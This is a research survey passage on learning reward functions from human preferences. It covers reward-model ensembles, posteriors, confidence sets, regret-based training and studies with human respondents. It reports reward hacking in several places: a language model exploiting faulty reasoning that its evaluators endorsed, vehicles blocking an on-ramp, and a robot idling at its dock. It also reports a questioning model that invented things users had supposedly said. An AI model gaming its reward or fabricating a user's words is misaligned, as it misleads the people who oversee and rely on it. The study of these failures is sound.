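An ensemble replaces the feasible set with a handful of networks, which designers train from different starting points or on different samples of the answers. Where the networks disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement can serve as a measure of uncertainty. To see what it misses, split each network's error on a response into a part *c* that all *J* networks share and an independent part *u* of its own. Afrin and Shihab show that

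variance of the average score's error = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*) / *J*

expected disagreement = Var(*u*) · (*J* − 1) / *J*

Adding networks reduces only the second term of the first equation, and the error they share doesn't appear in their disagreement. If each network's error has a variance of 1 and half of that is shared, averaging four networks reduces the variance to 0.625, the same as averaging 1.6 independent networks. Adding more networks can never do better than two independent ones. In a test with real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models.

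Analysis of the scores alone cannot reveal the error that all the networks share. If every network overrates long answers by 2 points, the scores are the same as if the networks were right and people valued long answers that much more. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as whether the answers to mathematics problems are correct.

Shared errors are likely in practice. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the policy trained on an ensemble of *n* unbiased reward models approaches the best attainable true reward at a rate of 1/√*n*, but also notes that designers often fine-tune all the members from the same base model, which can give them the same mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained on an ensemble's judgements of its mathematics. The model improved at first, but later its true accuracy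 fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, because it had found patterns of faulty reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed.

Ensembles still help somewhat. Afrin and Shihab had reward models choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the average score of five models gave a correct answer 10 percent of the time, about 3 percentage points more than a single model did on average. More than a third of the problems had a correct answer among the 32 attempts.

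### A posterior over part of the network

With a posterior, a system can draw as many plausible networks as it needs instead of training each one. But a Gaussian posterior requires a variance for every parameter and a covariance for every pair. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses small networks, but the connections between their two hidden layers have 4,096 parameters, and the covariance matrix for these alone would have nearly 17 million entries.

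Zhou and Biyik instead let the parameters vary in only 200 directions:

θ = θ\* + *A*·*z*

Here θ\* is a network trained on a few initial answers, the columns of *A* are the main directions in which the parameters moved during that training, and *z* is a list of 200 unknown numbers. After each new answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the mean and covariance of *z*. The filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, replaces the curved Bradley–Terry formula with a straight line at each step. The system then samples 100 networks and asks the question with the highest information gain.

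On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, the method predicted new preferences as well as or better than four alternatives, including an ensemble of five. It was also about five times as fast as the ensemble, because it didn't have to retrain on old answers. Its confidence matched its accuracy more closely than any alternative's did.

This posterior covers uncertainty only within the 200 directions, and it assumes one person whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns zero probability to reward functions outside those directions, just as the robot's prior did to a weight of 2.5. A Gaussian also has a single peak, so it can't represent two groups of users with opposite tastes. None of the five methods predicted well on answers from a crowd of people. The policies from all the methods performed about equally, so the better posterior did not clearly improve behaviour.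 Zhou and Biyik leave using the posterior against reward hacking to future work, and they don't know whether the approach will work for reward models the size of large language models.

### Confidence sets and pessimistic values

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, come closest to defining a feasible set. Their system has a fixed collection of recorded trajectories and can ask a person to compare some of them. Let *R* be a function that gives each trajectory a total reward, and let *R̂* be the one that best fits the answers. The confidence set contains every *R* in the model class for which

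Σᵢ [(*R*(τᵢ) − *R*(τ′ᵢ)) − (*R̂*(τᵢ) − *R̂*(τ′ᵢ))]² ≤ β

where τᵢ and τ′ᵢ are the trajectories in question *i*. A function stays in the set if it predicts nearly the same differences as the best fit on the questions already asked.

For each *R* in the set, the system finds the policy with the highest pessimistic value. A policy's pessimistic value is the lowest value it could have under *R*, given the recorded effects of actions. The policies found this way are the counterpart of the possibly optimal policies. The system then picks the two whose ranking is most in doubt, so that the first scores much higher under one *R* in the set and the second scores much higher under another. It asks the person to compare a trajectory from each.

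Yang and colleagues prove that the final policy's expected loss is at most the sum of two terms, one proportional to 1/√*N* for *N* recorded trajectories and the other proportional to 1/√*K* for *K* questions. The recordings must cover the situations that good policies reach. The class of reward functions must also have a small Eluder dimension, which roughly measures how many comparisons in a row can have surprising answers, given the answers before them. The proof therefore covers some nonlinear rewards but gives little assurance for a class so flexible that every new comparison can have a surprising answer.

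Nobody can search such a set of neural networks exactly, so the tested version uses an ensemble. It trains a value function *V* for each reward network and asks about the two trajectories with the largest

|(*V*ᵢ(τ) − *V*ⱼ(τ)) − (*V*ᵢ(τ′) − *V*ⱼ(τ′))|

for some pair of members *i* and *j*. If the cleaning robot's ensemble consisted of the weights 0 and 2, the members' values would differ by 20 minutes for policy A, 8 for B and 0 for C. The robot would compare A with C, which was also the best single question by expected value of information.

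When learning the final policy, the system reduces the discount factor wherever the ensemble's value estimates vary most. Because rewards in this model are never negative, a lower discount factor lowers those estimates. This protects against overestimates that the networks disagree about, but not against overestimates they share.

With only ten questions per task, the method scored an average of 65 on ten simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 57 for the best alternative. On seven tasks where all the versions used the reduced discount factor, questions chosen by the formula led to an average score of 83, compared with 58 for random questions and 57 for questions on which the reward networks disagreed. This supports the earlier finding that a system should ask about what affects the decision. But the recordings sometimes accounted for most of the score. On a pushing task, a policy trained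 with a reward of zero everywhere scored 57.5, and the full method scored 59.1.

### Pessimism about each response

Once a system has several scores for a response, it has to combine them into one reward for training. Common rules take the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are versions of

−β · log E[exp(−*r*/β)]

An imaginary adversary may replace the distribution of scores with a worse one, but incurs a penalty, set by β, for departing from the original. The result approaches the mean of the original scores as β grows, because the penalty leaves the adversary little room to change the distribution, and approaches the minimum score as β approaches zero. If the original scores follow a normal distribution, the result is exactly their mean minus their variance divided by 2β.

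The variance approximation can fail badly when a few networks in the ensemble score a response much lower than the rest. Suppose eight of ten networks score a response at 10 and two score it at 0. The mean is then 8 and the variance is 16.

| β | Full formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −8 |

At β = 0.5, the variance rule gives the response a lower score than any network did. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. With five members and normally distributed scores, the typical error is 71 percent.

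These rules also differ from maximin over policies because they apply to each response separately. Suppose one network scores two responses at 1 and −1, and another scores them at −1 and 1. A policy that picks each response half the time has an average score of 0 under both networks. But taking the minimum for each response repeats the step-by-step adversary's mistake and gives the policy −1, which is lower than its score under either network.

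In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) apply pessimism only to people's answers. They train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, to write reward functions for a maternal health programme that must decide whom to call. If *q* is the estimated probability that people prefer the first option, the adversary may move it by up to √(ρ·*q*(1 − *q*)). With ρ = 0.04, a probability of 0.5 can move to anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.9 only to between 0.84 and 0.96. Training therefore pushes the language model less strongly towards confidence on comparisons that divide people.

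They argue that more data will reduce uncertainty about prompts and responses, but not the inconsistency of human judgements. They also argue that training against an adversary who can change everything is too cautious, because the adversary can put weight on very unlikely prompts. This is a good argument when unreliable answers are the main problem, but it doesn't cover the case where the answers are right and the policy moves to responses that nobody compared.

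### Worst-case regret per prompt

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply minimax regret to language models. For each prompt, they allow every distribution over reward functions within a Wasserstein distance δ of the learned reward *r̂*. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. Here, distance is measured between the lists of rewards that two reward functions give to all possible responses to a prompt.

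Since the expected value of a policy depends only on the mean reward, this large set reduces to a simple one. For each prompt, it contains the mean rewards *s* with

Σᵢ |*s*ᵢ − *r̂*ᵢ| ≤ δ

so the total error over all responses is at most δ. If the policy can choose its response probabilities separately for each prompt, each prompt becomes its own minimax-regret problem. For response probabilities π, the maximum regret is

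δ + maxᵢ (*r̂*ᵢ − δ·πᵢ) − Σᵢ πᵢ·*r̂*ᵢ

The adversary does the most damage by adding the whole of δ to one response that scores well but that the policy rarely gives.

For the robot, a prompt is a flat and a response is a cleaning plan. Suppose the reward model scores two plans at 7 and 6 minutes, and δ is 2. A robot that always follows the first plan could lose 1 minute, because the second might really be worth 8. Following the second plan a quarter of the time reduces the maximum expected regret to 0.75 minutes. Maximising the worst-case value instead leads to an even split, even though the first plan has the higher score, because the adversary lowers the reward of whichever plan is more likely.

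Wang and colleagues prove that the regret rule achieves at least as much true value as the worst-case rule whenever the reward model ranks the responses correctly. But in that case, always giving the top-ranked response achieves even more. The theorem therefore shows that hedging loses less value under the regret rule, but it doesn't show that hedging is worthwhile.

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the algorithm works with samples. It builds on GRPO, a common training method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. The new algorithm adds a bonus to each score before this comparison. The bonus is based on δ times a softened version of the adversary's choice, which puts most weight on responses with a high *r̂*ᵢ − δ·πᵢ. δ increases as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the reward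 model is probably less accurate farther from that point.

They tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. Their evaluator was a separate reward model that they didn't use to update the policy. The table shows the highest evaluator score during training, measured as an improvement over the initial model and averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Highest evaluator score |
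|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO, an older standard method | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

The comparison between regret and worst-case value is convincing because both methods had the same information about δ. The advantage over GRPO is less certain. A version that gave the whole bonus to one sampled response and kept δ fixed reached only 1.17. Wang and colleagues also used a stronger reward model to calibrate δ and tune other settings, and a designer without one would need another outside check. The evaluator is a learned model from the same family as the reward model, so the two may share errors that the test can't detect.

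This feasible set, unlike the earlier ones, does not shrink as people answer questions, because the designer sets δ and the answers only move the set's centre. The maximum regret is therefore a guarantee only if the designer has chosen δ well.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

Designers can often write down a reward function that is mostly right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep this function and learn only a correction *h*, which is a neural network:

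*r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *r*_written(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *h*(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

The system trains a policy on the current reward, then asks a person to compare the policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as an existing routine. It updates *h* and repeats. The person therefore judges behaviour that the current reward encourages, which is where errors in the reward do harm.

The designer who rewarded the robot for being at its dock found that it sat there all day. The user prefers a trajectory from the old cleaning routine, and the system could fit that preference by raising the reward for everything in the routine or by lowering the reward for docking. The training objective favours the second option because, in addition to the usual prediction error, it penalises corrections to the preferred trajectory's reward. It also penalises corrections to either trajectory's reward when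 the written reward already ranks the pair correctly. Both penalties fade over time, in case the written reward is wrong in some other way.

The tests covered lockdown rules in a pandemic, insulin doses, traffic control and a small grid world. In the traffic problem, the written reward was the average speed, and the trained vehicles blocked a motorway on-ramp to keep the traffic moving. After two rounds of questions, the repaired rewards led to better policies than all the alternatives in three of the four problems, and in the traffic problem they matched a reward model learned from scratch. The final policies were at least as good as every alternative in all four. However, simulated users answered the questions. In the insulin problem, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

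Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, for one version of the method, total regret over *T* rounds grows only in proportion to √*T*, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The proof requires total reward to be linear in known features of the trajectory. The system must also compute the set of policies that could be optimal and sometimes compare the two it is most uncertain about. They state that defining such sets for complex, nonlinear rewards is intractable without further restrictions. In the tests, the system therefore always compared the current policy with the reference policy, and the √*T* bound does not apply.

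For this simpler choice of questions, a weaker theorem guarantees that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The theorem assumes error-free answers based on the quality of the decisions, and comparisons between all the trajectories that the two policies can produce. The simulated users made random errors and judged total reward, so the tests don't meet these conditions either. The guarantee is also of little use if the reference policy is poor.

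### Which guarantees carry over

The results that depend only on the rewards still hold. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, even when the rewards are not linear in the network's parameters. A system that maximises expected value can therefore plan with the mean reward, if it averages the networks' scores rather than their parameters. In a small MDP, a system can also use an ensemble's reward functions in the earlier linear programs for maximin and minimax regret. Because regret is convex in the reward, the resulting regret bound also holds for every weighted average of those functions.

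An ensemble includes only some of the networks that fit the answers, so it can't certify a policy as optimal, as πWitness or a check of the polytope's corners can. If all five networks agree on the best policy, the system has no reason to ask further questions, even though a sixth network that fits equally well might disagree. The limits on the number of questions don't carry over to neural networks, because they depend on the number of unknown weights. The bound for *OPRIDE* replaces this number with the Eluder dimension, which designers can't readily calculate for a large network.

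Freezing the whole network except its last layer is one way to recover the linear guarantees. Each score is then a weighted sum of the features that the frozen part computes, so every exact answer again cuts away part of the polytope of possible weights. Hahami and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version, which gives each score a normal distribution with little extra computation. But these guarantees depend on the frozen features, which may leave out something that matters to the user, such as scratches on the floor.

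Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, calculate the effect of inaccurate features in a related case, where the system must use a learned model to infer part of the state. Their bound on the error in the reward weights contains one term that vanishes as people answer more comparisons. A second term depends on the accuracy of the learned model, and more comparisons do not reduce it.

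## Studies with human respondents

Most of the question counts in earlier sections come from simulated users, who answer according to a fixed reward function, sometimes with random error. Simulation is still the usual first test. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) tested a method for personalising assistive robots on 30 simulated users before applying it to real ones. These simulated users make mistakes, and some gradually adapt to the robot, but what they value never changes. Real people can also lose patience and leave, or have no settled view of a trade-off until someone asks about it.

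### Learning weights for heart allocation

Zilberstein and colleagues tested their questioning method on members of several academic communities. Participants compared hypothetical results of the US heart-allocation system, each described by six outcomes. Two of the outcomes were transplant rates for disadvantaged groups: people from poor communities, and people whose blood type or antibodies make them hard to match.

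The 26 people who finished answered an average of 39.8 questions each (range 17 to 74), then ten more that tested the learned weights. Another 22 people gave up after an average of 8.3 questions, and the researchers excluded them from the results. Nearly half of those who started didn't finish, although the group was probably unusually patient (14 of the 26 who finished had doctorates). The study shows that 40 questions are feasible for motivated volunteers, but patients and the wider public might well give up sooner. If the people who gave up cared about different things from those who finished, the average weights are biased.

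The table shows the weights, scaled to add up to 1 for each person, and the simulated monthly results of three policies. The "largest gain first" policy uses no elicited weights and gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in years of life.

| Outcome | Average weight | Standard deviation | Current practice | Largest gain first | Optimised for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
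| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 | 4.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 0.20 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, poor communities | 0.09 | 0.08 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 0.16 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |

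Participants disagreed considerably. The standard deviation of the weights for hard-to-match patients is larger than the average, and since weights can't be negative, a few participants must have cared about this outcome far more than the rest did. The researchers averaged everyone's weights, which requires a common scale for comparing one person's gains with another's.

To find a good policy for the average weights, they trained a neural network on data from the first three months of 2019 and tested it on the rest of the year. It achieved 0.95 of the value of the best allocation an optimiser could find with full knowledge of later donors and patients, while current practice achieved 0.66. Both scores use the learned weights, so they show how well each policy serves those weights, not whether participants would like the result. A direct test would show participants the totals for both policies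 and ask which they prefer.

The simple policy already achieves 0.92, so most of the improvement over current practice doesn't depend on the elicited weights. The weights mainly improved equity, raising transplant rates by 5.4 and 3.3 percentage points for the two disadvantaged groups. Ratios like the 0.92 depend on where the value scale has its zero. Measuring how much of the gap between current practice and the hindsight optimum each policy closes avoids this problem. The optimised policy closes 84 percent of the gap, and the simple policy closes 77 percent.

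If the simulator predicts the outcomes correctly, the remaining uncertainty about the weights hardly affects the choice between the optimised policy and current practice. The optimised policy is better on every outcome except distance, and its gain in years of life is 2.7 times as large as its loss on distance, measured on the study's scales. Only someone who gave distance more than 2.7 times as much weight as years of life could prefer current practice. The average participant gave distance about a ninth as much weight as years of life.

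### What the prediction errors can mean

The learned weights correctly predicted 75.8 percent of answers to the ten test questions. This figure counts nearly every "too close to call" answer as an error, because two random outcomes almost never have exactly equal values. Without those 12 answers, accuracy was 80.0 percent. Counting predictions that miss by no more than 0.1 as correct raises accuracy to 91.2 percent of all answers, but that margin is generous, at about three quarters of the difference in value between the optimised policy and current practice.

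Some of the errors are probably carelessness. Predictions were 82.3 percent accurate for the 13 participants who explained at least one choice, which implies about 69 percent for the others. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that people who wrote explanations may have been more engaged. Repeating some questions would give a better measure of carelessness. If each answer matches a person's real preference with a probability of 80 percent, and errors are independent, two answers to the same question agree 68 percent of the time. Agreement that low would mean random error alone could explain the failed predictions. Agreement of 95 percent would suggest another cause, unless people remembered their earlier answers.

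Random errors also affect the weights. The cutting-plane phase allowed for errors of only 0.01 in each answer, yet about 18 percent of the clear preferences in the test contradicted the learned weights by more than that. If people answered the earlier questions no more reliably, the weights of many participants are probably off by more than the intended 0.05. In simulations where answers were off by up to 0.1, the error in the weights stayed below 0.35, but that limit is seven times the target.

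The weighted sum may also be the wrong model, for example because someone refuses to let survival fall below a certain level. To look for such preferences, the researchers gave three language models the participants' earlier answers and explanations. On the 130 test questions for the 13 people who wrote explanations, the models predicted between 65 and 73 percent of answers correctly. When they also received the learned weights, the best result was 103 correct answers (79 percent), compared with 107 for the weights alone. A hybrid that used the language model only for close calls did no better.

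This is a weak test of whether preferences are linear. Without the weights, the language models made worse use of the answers than a simple formula did, so they could easily have missed a real threshold. Fitting a formula with thresholds or diminishing returns to the same answers would be a more direct test.

The participants may also have formed their preferences while answering. Few people have already decided how many extra miles of transport a year of life is worth. Someone who works this out during the first 20 questions may answer the next 20 differently, but the system would treat all 40 answers as coming from one fixed set of weights. If this happened to participants, weights fitted to the later answers should predict the test answers better than weights fitted to the same number of earlier ones.

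### Preferences that depend on the question

The classic evidence that questioning can shape preferences comes from gambling experiments. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The long shot had a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $2. The students first chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and stated the lowest price at which they would sell each.

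A person with a fixed utility function should give the chosen bet the higher price. But of the 173 students, 127 set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Random mistakes can't explain this, because they would also produce many reversals in the opposite direction, and 144 students never made one. The students also weren't indifferent between the bets, since they rated their preferences just as strong when they later reversed them as when they didn't.

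In a further experiment, 14 students received careful instructions, gave choices and prices in three rounds with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets for real money. They still priced the long shot higher in 56 percent of cases where they had chosen the safer bet, compared with 11 percent for the opposite reversal. Lichtenstein interviewed a student who had chosen the safer bet all three times, priced it at 400 points each time, and priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

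Their explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the chance of winning matters more.

Economists tried to make preference reversals disappear. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes how David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible flaws in the earlier experiments, including that psychologists had run them, and designed their own study to remove these flaws. The reversals persisted. They became somewhat less common when Robert Reilly increased the possible losses and placed the money on a desk in front of the participants. Later studies eliminated them in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The experiments don't show whether experience revealed a preference people already had or the penalties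 taught them to be consistent.

Other theorists tried to save utility theory by giving up one of its less central axioms. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested a different possibility, that people's preferences are circular, by also having participants choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Only 10 percent of the reversals involved circular preferences. In the rest, people's prices were inconsistent with their choices. Most often, they had priced the long shot above the fixed sum but chose the sum when offered the two directly. Slovic adds that this doesn't show that the choices reflect people's true preferences and the prices are mistaken.

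The effect also appears outside gambling. In another experiment that Slovic describes, 67 percent of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 percent would choose the programme that saved more lives. People seem to give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose between options than when they fill in a missing value. Participants in the heart study always chose between options, so a different format might have given years of life a weight below 0.37. The test questions couldn't reveal this, because they used the same format.

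A reversal appears as a contradiction in a system that combines question types. Suppose the cleaning robot's user chooses between policies as if *w* were 0.4, but says that avoiding a unit of noise is worth 0.7 minutes. No single weight fits both sets of answers. The system could instead keep the whole range from 0.4 to 0.7 and treat it like an incomplete preference. If it then uses minimax regret without randomising, it chooses policy B, which loses at most 0.6 minutes, while A could lose 1.2.

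Slovic applies the idea of constructed preferences to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Heart allocation fits this description. Choosing how much weight to give the robot's noise fits it less well, because the user hears the noise every day and can correct an answer that turns out badly. It is therefore more reasonable to assume a fixed but unknown weight for the robot than for the transplant system.

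### Telling people what to attend to

If a question's format can shift attention between attributes, a system might also shift it deliberately. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu do this for a robot arm that has learned from demonstrations. A person who teaches the arm to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to the cup's distance from people. The demonstrations then give a misleading estimate of how much that distance matters.

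The method first sorts the features into three groups. A test based on the variance in the demonstrations identifies the features the teaching left unclear, and a language model identifies those irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. For features the person taught well, the system keeps the weights it learned from the demonstrations. It gives unclear features a flat prior, so their weights could be almost anything, and keeps the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the unclear features, so choosing questions by information gain automatically targets them. The robot also names the unclear feature and asks the person to focus on it.

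To interpret the answers, the system uses a Bradley–Terry model with a separate attention level βᵢ for each feature *i*:

Pr(choose *x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σᵢ βᵢ · *r*ᵢ · (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)))

Without a cue, all the attention levels are equal. With one, the system sets them to zero for every feature that it didn't name.

In simulations of two tasks, the new prior improved the reward of the system's top-ranked trajectories by an average of 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten, compared with standard active learning. The largest improvement was 30.8 percent, after four questions in one setting. When one feature was unclear, the cue helped at first, but performance declined as the system asked more questions. The answers provided information about the unclear feature but not about how to balance it against the others.

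For example, suppose the cleaning robot asks the user to focus on noise when comparing policies A and C. A user who follows the instruction chooses C because it is silent, however little noise bothers them. If answers are exact, this choice shows only that *w* is not negative. If the robot treated the answer as an ordinary comparison, it would conclude that *w* is at least 0.8. It would then rule out policy A, which is worth 7.5 minutes to a user with a weight of 0.25, and choose between B and C, which are worth 6 and 2 minutes to that user.

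In the user study, 12 participants each answered ten questions per task about carrying coffee. Both the new prior and the cue significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them worked best. The cue also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 out of 100. But participants didn't significantly prefer the versions with the cue. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features personally.

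These results probably overstate how well the whole method would work, because the researchers gave the system the correct list of unclear features and a simulated teacher provided the demonstrations. In the simulations, wrongly labelling a well-taught feature as unclear did harm, because the system discarded what it had already learned about that feature.

The study also can't show whether the cue changes what people want. The researchers told participants the task's four goals, showed them good examples and scored the learned reward against those goals. Participants were therefore reporting someone else's preferences, and a cue that helped them apply the right goal counted as an improvement. If participants had reported their own preferences, the researchers would have had no known goals to score the learned reward against.

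The gambling experiments suggest that the cue would affect people's answers. Slovic cites a study by Schkade and Johnson that tracked what people looked at on a screen. People who reversed their preferences spent a larger share of their time looking at the payoffs when setting prices than when choosing, while that share differed little for those who didn't reverse. To test this for the robot, researchers could let people decide for themselves what matters, give the cue to a random half, and later ask everyone to compare complete trajectories without it. If the two groups still preferred different trajectories, the cue would have changed more than the answers to individual questions. Until someone runs such a test, a system that uses cues should also ask some questions without them.

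### Five questions for a new user

Many people in the heart study left after a few questions, so it matters how much a system can learn from very few. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows five questions about how a chatbot should write its answer. Each task has 20 to 30 relevant criteria, such as humour or formal definitions, but a typical user cares about only two to four of them, so asking about criteria at random would usually miss the ones that matter.

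The method learns which preferences tend to go together from other users' complete profiles. For instance, a new user who dislikes a conversational tone may be more likely to want formal definitions. After each answer, the system updates its predictions for all the criteria, including those it never asks about. The tested version uses linear regression with about 12,000 parameters.

The table shows how well the chatbot's answers matched the users' preferences. A score of 0 means no better than a generic answer, and 100 means as good as an answer written with the user's full profile.

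| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Five questions and learned correlations | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |
| Five questions, reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Five questions, prompting only | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |

Five questions added only four to six points to what the system achieved by assuming that everyone is average, so most of its success comes from knowing the population. Choosing the questions carefully mattered even less. Random questions did almost as well when the system used the learned correlations, and adaptive ones saved about one question per user. The 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning did worse than the average profile in three of the four subjects. It tended to ask everyone the same questions, and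 in mathematics it never adapted to the answers.

A language model simulated every test user from a written profile. It gave short answers and said it had no strong preference about anything outside the profile, whereas real people might form a preference on the spot and answer anyway. Earlier checks with people supported the realism of the benchmark's users and scoring, but Bose and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test inconsistent or changing preferences. The correlations also come from the benchmark's profiles and may be weaker among real users.

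One additional experiment shows how simulated users can mislead researchers. When the simulated users were more cooperative and elaborated on their answers, the reinforcement-learning model learned to invent things they had supposedly said earlier. The simulated users went along with this, but a real person would be more likely to object.

Learned correlations could still be useful in studies like the one on heart allocation. The weights of people who finish could provide a prior for those who leave after eight questions, so researchers would not have to discard the incomplete responses. The estimates would be least reliable for people with unusual priorities, such as the few who gave most weight to hard-to-match patients, because eight answers might not move their estimates far from the average.
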